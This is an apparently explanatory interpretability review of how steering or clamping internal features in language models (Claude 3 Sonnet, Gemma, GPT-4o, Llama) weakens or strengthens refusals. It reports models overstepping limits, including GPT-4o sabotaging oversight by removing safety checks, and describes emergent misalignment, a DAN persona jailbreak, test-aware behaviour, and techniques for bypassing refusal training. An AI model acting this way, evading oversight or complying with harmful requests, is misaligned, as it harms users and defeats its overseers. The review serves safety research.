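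This is almost the reverse of the scam experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet. Both requests were about getting money from someone, and neither mentioned deception. Clamping a scam feature at its natural maximum made Gemma refuse a request it otherwise answered, while clamping one at ten times its natural maximum made Claude write a scam email instead of refusing. The experiments used different models and dictionaries, and Anthropic's clamp covered the reply as well as the request. In the earlier toy model, a strong clamp on the request alone left the model refusing, while a clamp on the reply made it comply. The Gemma and Claude experiments fit that pattern, although they weren't designed to test it.

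Lee, Breck and Arditi also measured how the refusal signal on the hugging request changed with the strength of the top three features. The signal peaked when the features were near their natural maximum, which is some evidence for the toy model's assumption that the refusal score stops rising there. If the same holds for Claude's scam feature, a clamp at 10× would produce no more refusal than a clamp at 1×, and possibly less. Something else would still have to make Claude write the email.

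However, the evidence is thin. The project started as a two-week sprint, and one author later called the three prompts "very cherry-picked". He thought the method worked for requests near the border between refusal and compliance, though even there it was sensitive to phrasing, and that it gave less interpretable features for other requests. Claude's request for money may also have been a borderline case.

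The match between Gemma's reasons for refusing and the steered features is weaker evidence than it seems. A reader of the post pointed out that models often decide to refuse and then invent a justification. The author agreed, but noted that the reasons here did correspond to the steered features. The change in the refusal signal is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anything Gemma wrote, and randomly chosen features changed it less.

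For the hugging request, the features with the most negative sensitivity concerned social gestures, farewells and greetings. Turning these up should lower the refusal signal, presumably because they make the request look friendly. They are plausible suppressors of refusal, but they represent harmless subjects, and the features for harmful subjects in this ranking raised the signal.

### What a search along the refusal direction cannot find

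Both projects looked for features that support refusal. Yeo and colleagues kept only candidates that pointed along the refusal direction, and scored them by whether suppressing them led the model to comply. Their method would have missed a feature that competes with refusal, since its direction need not resemble the refusal direction and suppressing it would make the model less likely to comply.

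Yeo and colleagues restricted the pool of features because, when they ranked Gemma's features by estimated effect alone, the top ones often concerned things like creativity or programming syntax, and suppressing them did little to refusals. They treated these features as noise, and most of them probably were. But a feature for carrying out a task might also look irrelevant in a search for refusal features, even though it could contribute to a harmful reply. The researchers acknowledge that the restriction may be suboptimal because it depends on the quality of the refusal direction. It also means that finding no competing features is not evidence that there are none.

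For each harmful request, Ding and colleagues let the model begin its reply without steering and looked for the features that most supported the opening words, whatever their relation to refusal. For a disguised request about money laundering, these included features for obtaining drugs and for looking up private addresses. The features therefore seem to represent something broader than the words in the request.

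With no steering, the larger of the two Qwen models gave harmful replies to 90.3% of the disguised requests and refused 3.7%. Switching off a comparable number of random features left the harmful share at 90.4%. The researchers then tried each half of their method separately. Strengthening refusal features increased refusals, but many replies were still harmful. Switching off the features that supported the harmful reply reduced harmful replies, but many of the new replies were harmless without being refusals. Together, the two changes cut harmful replies to 26.3% and raised refusals to 63.7%.

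Harmful replies seem to depend on a separate signal from refusals, because if a single signal decided between refusing and complying, strengthening it enough should have worked without the other change. Ding and colleagues also report almost no overlap between the two sets of features, but this is partly because their scoring penalizes features that look as if they belong to the other set.

These base models showed little sign of a suppressed refusal signal. If a strong one had been present, switching off the support for the harmful reply should have produced many refusals, but it mostly produced harmless text that was not a refusal. Ding and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as operational, not as a complete circuit.

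Suppressing harm-related features therefore led to fewer refusals in one study and fewer harmful replies in the other. The two groups chose their features for different purposes. Yeo and colleagues measured how harm features affected the refusal signal before the reply began, whereas Ding and colleagues intervened only while the model was writing. The same fraud feature could help trigger a refusal when it is active on the request and support fraudulent text when it is active in the reply.

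Researchers could check this by running both searches on the same chat model and looking for features that both find. They would need to repeat the check with more than one dictionary, since Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that dictionaries trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A scam feature found by both searches would be a good candidate for one that makes a model refuse at its natural strength and comply when clamped far above it.

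## GPT-4o and later production models: features for harmful personas and jailbreak-like prompts

The harm features that Yeo and colleagues studied in Gemma and Llama represent what a request is about. OpenAI researchers found a feature in GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that seems to represent the kind of character who is speaking. When they increased its activation, GPT-4o answered ordinary questions like a villain. A villain presumably wouldn't refuse to write a scam email, so a feature like this might get past refusal training without representing fraud. OpenAI's published figures support this idea less than one might expect.

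### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned to behave badly in one narrow area also starts behaving badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that weren't about code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 invented exchanges in which the assistant gave incorrect advice in one of eight domains, such as health, law or car maintenance. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes a model trained on bad car advice. When a user asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank.

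### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues looked for the features that the fine-tuning had changed. Their dictionary has 2.1 million features for the middle layer of GPT-4o and, like Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, was trained on pretraining text rather than chats. They ran the same test conversations through the model before and after fine-tuning, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and took the difference. They did this for nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose most on average.

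A feature can rise after fine-tuning without causing anything. The researchers therefore steered each of the 1,000 features in the original GPT-4o and looked for malicious answers. Their method adds a fixed amount of the feature's direction to every token:

x′ = x + s × n × d

Here d is the feature's direction, n is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, and s is the steering strength. For a feature that is usually off, this steering is nearly equivalent to clamping.

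The researchers began with a strength of 0.4. They then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 for the 40 features with the strongest effect and kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the replies were garbled or off-topic. The study focuses on the ten features that made the model most misaligned within this limit.

These are probably gentler interventions than Anthropic's 10× clamps. Adding a perpendicular vector 0.4 times as long as the original leaves everything else at about 93% of its strength after rescaling, and one 0.75 times as long leaves 80%, compared with 62% in the invented example of a 10× clamp.

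### What activates the feature

In pretraining text, the feature with the largest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include German airmen joking about attacks on civilians, a scheming character in fan fiction, and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature.

In a public collection of real chats, the feature was most active on jailbreak prompts, replies to successful jailbreaks, and passages that users had flagged as offensive. According to OpenAI, it responds most to prompts that ask the model to play an abnormal character, such as the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak.

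The researchers checked this with 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. They used another model, o3-mini, to pick out "persona jailbreaks", which describe a rule-breaking character in detail and tell the model to adopt it. The feature's peak activation distinguished persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with a score of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. The score is the probability that a random persona jailbreak activates the feature more strongly than a random prompt from the other group, so chance is 0.5.

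The passages that users flagged as offensive fit the feature's name less well, since a user who complains about an offensive text isn't asking the model to play a character. The feature could stand for toxic talk in general, as the hatred feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to. Its high score against other jailbreaks is the best evidence that it concerns characters. The steered model's replies also read like those of a comically evil character.

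### Turning the feature up and down

The main test uses 44 short prompts. In most, the user asks for advice or an opinion, such as whether someone can go scuba diving without training, or what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o grades each reply from 1 to 5 for how evil it is, and a 4 or 5 counts as misaligned.

The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0% of the time. Turning up the toxic persona feature raised this to 57%, about the same as in the models trained on incorrect advice (56% to 71%). The coherence limit allowed up to 10% of the steered replies to be garbled or off-topic. OpenAI acknowledges that some ended abruptly and describes steering as something of a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

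Turning the feature down, under the same 10% limit, reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Misalignment fell from about 20% to almost zero in the model trained on insecure code, but more remained in the model trained on bad legal advice. Other features presumably contribute to the legal model's behaviour. OpenAI plots these reductions but doesn't state the final rates.

Fine-tuning probably turns the feature up because doing so lowers the training loss. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o, without changing any weights, made the model better at predicting the wrong answers in all the incorrect-advice datasets.

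### Requests the model normally refuses

The main test can't show whether the feature overrides refusals. Most of its prompts are questions that an assistant would ordinarily answer, and the score leaves out refusals because the researchers sampled a new reply whenever the model refused. If a steered model refused half the time and 57% of its other replies were malicious, it would score 57%, although fewer than 30% of all its replies were malicious.

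Wang and colleagues also ran a wider test of 179 prompts covering several categories of bad behaviour. One category is "harmful non-refusal", which, judging by its name, is the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Toxic persona turned up | Sarcasm/satire turned up | Models fine-tuned on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0% | 57% | 38% | 56–71% |
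| Power-seeking | 0% | 68% | 78% | 59–79% |
| Illegal recommendations | 0% | 54% | 43% | 83–96% |
| Satirical or absurd answers | 1% | 1% | 39% | 0–14% |
| Harmful non-refusal | 10% | 11% | 38% | 17–72% |

With the toxic persona feature turned up, GPT-4o recommended illegal acts in more than half of its answers in that category, but it complied with harmful requests hardly more often than before. A feature can apparently make a model give bad advice unprompted without making it stop refusing harmful requests. This resembles the unsafe-code result in Sonnet, where the clamp worsened the answer to a request that the model would have answered anyway.

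The near-absence of an effect isn't conclusive. One category in a set of 179 prompts can't contain many harmful requests. The coherence limit also kept the steering strength down, and stronger steering might have changed the result. The grader may also not have counted theatrical replies that gave no real help as compliance.

A feature for sarcasm and satire raised harmful non-refusal much more, to 38%. The feature isn't specifically about malice, so this is odd if harmful compliance comes from a malicious character. Some of these replies may have been jokes, since the feature made 39% of answers across the test satirical or absurd. A feature for sarcasm in fiction raised the rate to 22% and made 59% of answers satirical or absurd. The other eight features, including the toxic persona, left harmful non-refusal between 10% and 14%, so steering GPT-4o at roughly these strengths doesn't by itself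 disable refusals.

The fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests more often than the original GPT-4o, at rates between 17% and 72%. But fine-tuning changes many features at once, and this comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on correct advice. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened refusals, so part of the increase may be unrelated to personas.

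Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on losing refusal training. OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o to answer every query, filtering refusals out of its training data. Before it was fine-tuned on incorrect advice, this version scored 7% on the main misalignment test because of bad behaviour in a few narrow areas. The fine-tuning made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the safety-trained version.

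### Is a change of character a separate mechanism?

The persona results suggest another way a clamp could bypass refusal training. Developers train the assistant character to refuse, but pretraining text contains many characters who never would. If clamping a feature makes the model write as one of them, the model might still represent a request as harmful but not refuse it.

Something like this seems possible in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where inhibiting the features for human-assistant conversations removed the stock refusal. The toy model can represent this if its refusal score is multiplied by A, a number for how strongly the model is writing as the assistant:

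R = A × min(5F, 5)

When A is 1, nothing changes. If a persona feature lowers A to 0.4 on an ordinary scam request (F = 1), the refusal score falls from 5 to 2 and the probability of refusal falls from 0.92 to 0.38, even though the scam feature is as active as before and nothing has strengthened compliance.

In this version of the persona account, clamping a persona feature changes the model's representation of the assistant, which lowers the refusal signal, and the model complies. In the simplest suppressor account, the feature lowers the refusal signal more directly. If the persona account is right, the clamp should weaken refusals on every harmful subject, leave the harmfulness signal high, and lose its effect when researchers restore the assistant's representation. A scam feature that suppressed refusal more directly might affect only requests about scams.

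A villain persona could also compete with the refusal signal, making harmful text more likely while the signal stays on. One of the paper's examples looks more like this. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for writing insecure code. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, it wrote several times in its chain of thought that it couldn't suggest anything illegal. It then reasoned that it could portray ChatGPT as "DAN", the character from the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, and answered with a list of crimes. The model had therefore already written down its reasons for declining when it adopted the character. However, written reasoning isn't the internal refusal signal, and this model had been trained without safety data.

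"Persona" therefore describes what a feature represents, but not how it affects refusals. The feature could lower the refusal signal or outweigh it. Measuring refusal features on persona jailbreaks, as Yeo and colleagues did on disguised requests, would help show which. It would be especially helpful if researchers also suppressed the toxic persona feature and checked whether the model refused again. OpenAI's detection scores show that the feature is associated with these prompts, but they don't show that it makes the prompts work.

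Outside researchers could try this on open models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) looks for similar features in Llama and Qwen. Its dictionaries are public, and researchers can steer the features through an online interface.

Features for subjects, as well as personas, can make GPT-4o misbehave. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on examples of cheating at coding tasks and repeated their search. Turning up a feature that responds to descriptions of crimes increased "oversight sabotage" in the original GPT-4o more than turning up any other feature. In this test, the model can remove safety checks to do better at its task. Like the scam feature in Sonnet, the crime feature represents a subject.

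### A feature for the assistant

Bad-advice training also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. The feature with the largest fall, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is active on instructional writing and, in chats, on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning it back up at a strength of 0.4 brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of replies incoherent. Every other feature that reduced misalignment made the replies less coherent.

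Turning down assistant features in the original GPT-4o had limited power to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned persona features drive bad behaviour, while the assistant features protect against it. This fits the Sonnet experiment, where turning down the assistant-dialogue feature didn't make Claude hostile.

The feature's position also matters for refusal because the feature is most active on the markers between the request and the reply. Yeo and colleagues found refusal features most active on these markers, and Zhao and colleagues weakened refusals just by removing them. The model may use the markers to represent that an assistant is about to speak, and refusal may depend on that representation. But OpenAI tested the feature on open-ended prompts, not harmful requests, so it is unclear whether turning it up would restore refusals or turning it down would remove them.

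### Newer production models

Developers' reports on newer models contain some related work, but little of it tests refusals directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, lists sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs among the tools the company tried in assessing the model's alignment.

The result closest to a refusal experiment concerns evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it may be in a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness led to "modest increases" in cooperation with harmful system prompts and in misuse. A system prompt contains the instructions that a company deploying the model places before the conversation. Inhibition had limited effects on Anthropic's other evaluations.

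Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse when nothing suggests a test, in which case its safety scores somewhat overstate its safety. Or noticing that a request looks like a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in real use as well as in evaluations. If so, inhibiting evaluation awareness removes a trigger for refusal, much as inhibiting the danger features did in Haiku.

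The intervention is also negative, so it provides little evidence about the upward clamps that produced the scam email. The quoted passage gives no rates for the increases and no comparison with other directions, and the "representations" it describes may not be dictionary features. A general disturbance of the model could also produce a modest increase, although the limited effects on other evaluations make that less likely.

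## Random directions and unrelated features as a control

The clamp that made Claude 3 Sonnet write a scam email added a very long vector to the residual stream in the direction that represents scam emails. On the general disruption account, the vector's length alone was enough to stop the refusal. To test this, researchers have to add equally long vectors in directions unrelated to the request.

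### Pushing in random directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) did this with chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories of harm. Without steering, the models complied with none of them.

The researchers added a vector to the residual stream at one layer, on every token of the request and reply except special formatting markers. They set its length to a multiple c of the average activation length at that layer, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The vector pointed either in a random direction or in the direction of a feature from a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 (8B). As in the Haiku experiments, the models always output their most likely next token.

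A separate model, Qwen3 (8B), judged whether each reply was harmful and counted nonsense and repetition as safe. When people checked its verdicts, 94% of the replies it had labeled harmful were harmful.

| Model | Push | Strength (c) | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | None | 0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1,000 random directions, middle layer | 0.75 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1,000 features, layer 19 of 32 | 0.75 | 4.6% |
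| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1,000 random directions, middle layer | 0.5 | 3.8% |

The rate of harmful replies varies widely by type of request. When steered in random directions, Llama gave harmful replies to requests involving fraud or deception 13% of the time, but to requests for sexual content only 0.1% of the time. Each category has only ten requests, so one or two that are especially sensitive to steering could account for most of the 13%.

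Longer random vectors can make a model comply more often. On a single request for bomb-making instructions, adding random vectors made Llama comply 18% of the time at c = 2. Falcon's rate on the same request peaked at 3%, at c = 0.75, and then fell because its replies turned into nonsense. The 10× clamp in the earlier invented example added a vector about 1.25 times as long as a typical activation, which is between the strength in the table and c = 2.

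The equal rates for features and random directions in Llama are misleading, because the researchers steered the features at layer 19 and the random directions at an earlier layer. Random directions had much less effect on the bomb request at later layers, so the features were probably somewhat more effective. When both were tested on that request at the same layer and strength, features did better by 1 to 4 percentage points. With 1,000 vectors of each kind and rates of around 5%, a 4-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but a 1-point gap could be.

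A random feature seems to weaken refusal slightly more than a random direction. This is plausible because the model uses the feature's direction, and later layers are more likely to respond to it.

A feature's content mattered less than one might expect. Of the 1,000 features, 817 produced a harmful reply to at least one of the 100 requests, and the most effective did so for 35. (The paper gives the number of features that did so for five or more requests as 353 in the text but 668 in a caption.) The most effective features stood for things like modal verbs, lists of options and brand identity. A feature that worked on one category of harm was usually not much more likely than average to work on another.

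However, Korznikov and colleagues compared sampled features with random directions and did not test whether a feature for a harmful subject is especially good at defeating refusals on that subject. Testing this for the scam email would require measuring how often a fraud feature gets a harmful reply to a fraud request and comparing that rate with the 13% that random directions achieved.

### A scam email from a feature for brand identity

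One of their examples closely resembles the Claude experiment. They used a public interface run by Goodfire, the company that trained the dictionary, to increase the brand-identity feature in Llama 3.1 (8B) at the default settings. They then asked for a scam email that would get someone to reveal their social security number. Llama first said it wasn't going to write a scam email, and then wrote one.

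This request was more explicit than the one Claude refused, which only asked for an email requesting money, and the feature was unrelated to fraud. A steered model can evidently write a scam email without a scam feature being clamped, at least when the user explicitly asks for a scam. In Claude's case, the scam feature may have mattered mainly for the email's content, since the user hadn't mentioned deception.

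The opening disclaimer looks like a sign that some tendency to refuse survived into the reply and was then overridden. The researchers call this pattern "disclaimer-then-compliance". On another harmful request, the steered model presented its answer as fiction. But Llama may have learned to put disclaimers before sensitive material regardless of its refusal signal.

The researchers chose the brand-identity feature because it had already overridden refusals on many requests, so the example shows that this can happen but not that it is typical.

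### Why refusal might give way before fluency

At c = 0.75, Llama's score on MMLU fell by less than 1%, even though that strength stopped some refusals. One likely reason is that a refusal depends heavily on the first few words. O'Brien and colleagues note that once a model has begun to comply, it rarely switches to refusing, because the most likely next words continue the compliant reply. A small early push can therefore change the whole answer. Fluency depends on every word, so a model can usually recover from one odd choice.

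*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that jailbreaks became much more successful under steering that had a harmless purpose, such as making a model more compliant or making it answer in the JSON data format. The steering made refusal openings less likely, and it also moved the model's representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones.

Another reason may be that the tests can only detect changes in one direction. Suppose a request has a refusal margin m, the refusal score minus the compliance score in the earlier toy model. A random push changes the margin by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. If the model complies whenever the margin drops below zero, then

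P(comply) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. A compliance rate of 4.6% corresponds to a margin of about 1.7s, and the 13% for fraud corresponds to about 1.1s. The push needn't have any special connection with refusal to produce these rates. Half of the pushes would make refusal stronger, but this can't show up on requests that the model already refuses every time.

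Clamping an unrelated feature can change how a model responds to both safe and unsafe requests. O'Brien and colleagues found an example while searching for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini. They clamped 52 features, one at a time, to an activation of 12 and tested each on a sample of 250 requests. One feature turned out to represent Western philosophy. Clamping it lowered refusals of unsafe requests from 57.5% to 34% and raised refusals of safe requests from about 6% to 30%, so the model refused both kinds at nearly the same rate.

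That is consistent with a push that disrupts the model's decision about whether to refuse. It doesn't show that Phi-3 Mini gave harmful help, because a reply that drifts into philosophy also isn't a refusal.

The other 51 features are evidence that not every large push defeats refusal. The clamp was strong, since the same setting roughly halved Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score when applied to the main refusal feature. Yet the typical feature in the search lowered refusals of unsafe requests by only about 5 points, and just three lowered them by more than 15. When OpenAI steered ten features in GPT-4o, eight left its compliance with harmful requests close to the usual 10%. Suppressing random features in Gemma and Llama also barely affected refusals.

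### Does the push overlap with refusal?

Korznikov and colleagues checked whether the features that broke refusals pointed against the refusal direction, and found that the features' cosine similarities with it were near zero. Steering worked best in the early and middle layers. The researchers suggest that it interferes with how the model forms a refusal, before there is a complete refusal signal to cancel.

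The near-zero similarities rule out direct subtraction of the refusal signal at the steered layer, but later layers could still respond to a perpendicular push by producing a weaker refusal signal. Researchers would have to measure the signal in those layers to find out.

For directions that target a behaviour, direct overlap with the model's representation of refusal does seem to matter. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models from three families. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its rate of harmful compliance from 4% to 42%. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the success of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. The researchers attribute these effects to overlap between the steering vectors and the part of the activation space that represents refusal.

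*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* describes a way to repair such vectors. The researchers found that a single direction in a steering vector caused the damage to safety. When they removed this direction, the model's safety recovered and the intended steering effect mostly survived.

These findings can fit together. A random vector has almost no overlap with any particular direction, so it would break refusals only occasionally and for reasons specific to the request. A vector built from contrasting examples of a behaviour can include a component of refusal and weaken refusal much more consistently. The scam feature could be of either kind. Repeating the clamp after removing any safety-damaging component from the feature's direction would help to show which.

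### What a fair control needs

The control should add a vector of the same length as the clamp does, at the same layer and on the same tokens, because each of these can change the result on its own. A clamp raises the feature to a fixed value, so the added length varies slightly from token to token, and the control should match that variation.

One control direction isn't enough. If random directions work on 13% of fraud requests, a single one will usually fail, and the tested feature will look special even though it may have succeeded by chance. Suppose researchers try a scam feature and 19 unrelated directions on one request, and only the scam feature works. If it were no different from the others, the chance that it was the one that worked would be 1 in 20.

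The unrelated directions should include real features as well as random vectors, because features seem slightly more disruptive. A direction that represents a rival explanation is also a useful control. In *PRISM* (2026), for example, a control direction learned only from refusals changed compliance at least as much as the direction under test.

Finally, someone has to check that the replies are coherent and do what the harmful request asked. This check probably explains why Korznikov and colleagues report rates of a few percent, while an earlier experiment that only counted refusals found that a random feature removed nearly all of them.

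The scam email meets the last requirement fairly well, since it is fluent and asks for money on a doubtful pretext. But Templeton and colleagues published one reply under one feature, with no other direction for comparison. If unrelated directions made Claude comply as often as they did Llama, about one in eight would have produced compliance on a fraud request. The chance that at least one of ten such directions worked would be about 75% if they were independent. A single success is therefore weak evidence that the concept of a scam caused Claude to agree, though the calculation doesn't show that the result was luck, because the scam feature's name suggested the experiment and the feature wasn't picked at random.

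The evidence is weaker still if Claude's original refusal was borderline. About 31% of random pushes would overturn the refusal of a request with a margin of only 0.5s.

### Directions built from a few examples

Templeton and colleagues compared features in Claude 3 Sonnet with directions they built from a few example texts about a concept. They found that these directions mostly failed to steer the model where the corresponding features succeeded.

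The features were better than the example-based directions at making Claude write about a subject, which is evidence that the choice of direction matters, not just how long the vector is. Both kinds of direction targeted the same subject, so the features' advantage presumably comes from representing it more cleanly. A direction built from a handful of texts can easily pick up their style or length along with their topic.

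But the comparison measures whether steering makes the model express a concept, not whether it stops a refusal. A random vector won't make a model write about drugs, but it sometimes gets a harmful answer. A direction that fails to bring up its intended subject could also weaken refusal. To control for the size of the intervention, the researchers would have to use vectors of equal length and count the refusals for both.

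A failure with a few examples doesn't mean that simple averages can't find good directions, since the refusal direction is itself a difference between averages. More examples might narrow the gap between features and simple directions.

### What a well-chosen feature costs

Clamping has side effects even when researchers pick the feature carefully. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their refusal experiment on Llama 3.1 (8B) with two features and tested general ability with MMLU and with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

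| Setting in Llama 3.1 (8B) | Unsafe requests refused | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 59.8% | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| First refusal feature, clamped to 2.5 | 76.5% | 38.9% | 62.0% |
| Second refusal feature, clamped to 2.0 | 76.5% | 76.6% | 63.4% |

Clamping the first feature cut Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems by about half. Clamping the second raised refusals by the same amount but lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. The second feature's lower clamp explains part of the difference, but even at a clamp of 2.5, accuracy with that feature was still 60.7%. Because the dictionary's directions all have length one, equal clamps add vectors of nearly equal length. The damage therefore depends on direction as well as length, and a control that matches only length may not match the harm.

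O'Brien and colleagues compared the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini with the philosophy feature to test whether the loss of general ability comes from steering a refusal feature in particular or from feature steering in general. Clamping the philosophy feature could damage general ability even more. In one reply, the steered model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss seems to be a general problem with feature steering, and the researchers don't offer a mechanism for it.

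Weaker clamps can have much smaller side effects. Clamping two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini together, each to 4 instead of 12, reduced the success rate of attacks that append optimised strings of tokens from 53.8% to 13.0%. MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to strengthen refusals, but it also means that the side effects of a very high clamp may come largely from its strength and little from the feature.

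Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* found the same dependence on steering strength with the social-bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet, along with side effects you wouldn't expect from the features' names.

Researchers may be able to predict some of these side effects before steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, sampled 300 features in each of four small or medium-sized models, including Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.1 (8B). He measured how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts:

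stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

Here Δᵢ is the change that steering causes in the next-token scores in context i, and Δ̄ is the average change over all contexts. A stability of 1 means that the feature shifts the scores in the same direction in every context. He also counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

Duan then tried to predict both measures from properties he could measure without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours and which features tend to be active with it. He predicted side effects better from these properties than from the feature's frequency or typical strength alone. The predictions were weaker in Gemma, and the most useful properties differed between models. When he used them to choose features that should steer cleanly, those in GPT-2 were better on both measures,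 while those in Llama disturbed fewer other features but weren't more consistent.

These tests added a single unit of the feature's direction to the last token of ordinary encyclopaedia text, which is presumably a much smaller change than a 10× clamp on every token. They also didn't include harmful requests. A feature that steers cleanly by Duan's measures could still be one of the features that turn a borderline refusal into compliance.

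## Where refusal training acts in the network

Pushing a model's activations in a random direction can stop a refusal and still leave the model fluent and almost as good at exams. This would make sense if refusal training had changed only a small part of the computation. On this view, a model learns about fraud, weapons and abuse during pretraining, and refusal training adds a narrow decision step, late in the network, that turns signs of harm into a refusal. The model would keep its knowledge of harmful subjects and its ability to write about them. A clamp on a scam feature would only have to get the reply past the decision step, without undoing any training.

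The evidence broadly supports this view, but models differ, and some refuse harmful requests even before refusal training.

### What models keep without the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers had trained some of the models for safety with supervised fine-tuning and others with preference optimisation. With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing 100 harmful instructions. A separate safety classifier also judged many more of their replies unsafe, so the models could evidently still write what their training had taught them to withhold.

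The models also kept their general abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, so removing the direction had some side effects.

Llama 2 has a default system prompt that tells it to avoid harmful content. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the 70-billion-parameter version, the model gave harmful replies to 62.9% of a standard set of requests without this prompt, but to only 4.4% with it. They suspect that the model could still follow the prompt's instructions. If so, it could still tell which requests were harmful, and had lost only the tendency to decline them without being told.

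These results don't show where in the network refusal training acted, because changes in many layers could all affect the same direction.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues give more detail about the steps between reading a request and refusing it. They compared the last token of the user's request with the last of the fixed markers that follow it. At each position they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused (μ_R) and for harmless requests that it accepted (μ_A). They then scored other activations h by which average was closer:

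s(h) = cos(h, μ_R) − cos(h, μ_A)

The model's mistakes help distinguish scores that track harmfulness from scores that track refusal. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly scored as harmful, and harmless requests that it refused mostly scored as harmless. At the last marker, the scores matched whether the model accepted or refused, regardless of whether the request was harmful. This pattern held in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

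The models therefore seem to represent harm by the end of the request and to compute the decision to refuse while processing the markers. That would explain why Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% when the researchers removed the markers. But chat models have rarely processed conversations without the markers, so the unfamiliar format may account for part of the drop. Llama 3 also still refused more than half of the harmful requests, so refusal can't depend on the markers alone.

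Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues used a reply-inversion test to distinguish their effects. The model is instructed to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't, so a general tendency to decline shouldn't produce "Certainly". On harmless requests, the shift towards "Certainly" came mainly from adding the harmfulness direction. On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", as if it now saw no harm, while subtracting the refusal direction didn't change its answer.

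The test is better evidence about harmfulness than about refusal. A refusal direction might promote words like "No", so a model that keeps answering "No" might be keeping its judgement or might only be more likely to produce negative words. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma (7B), the model did claim harm, declining to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. It may have made up this reason after it had started to refuse.

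The harmfulness result may not hold in every model either. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar test on newer models. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 23% of Llama 3.1's. But in a stricter test on Llama, with a random direction of the same length as a control, the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

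Zhao and colleagues also trained their models to accept harmful requests, using between 50 and 400 examples. The models began to accept harmful requests that weren't among the examples, but their harmfulness signal hardly changed. Fifty examples are too few to teach a model much about crime, so the models presumably had the information needed to answer before this training.

The researchers report a similar result for the refusal signal, and this result fits the idea of a narrow decision step less well. If the signal stayed on and the models complied anyway, the new training must have changed something that comes after the signal or competes with it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this kind of fine-tuning mainly affects the style of the response.

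### Models before and after training

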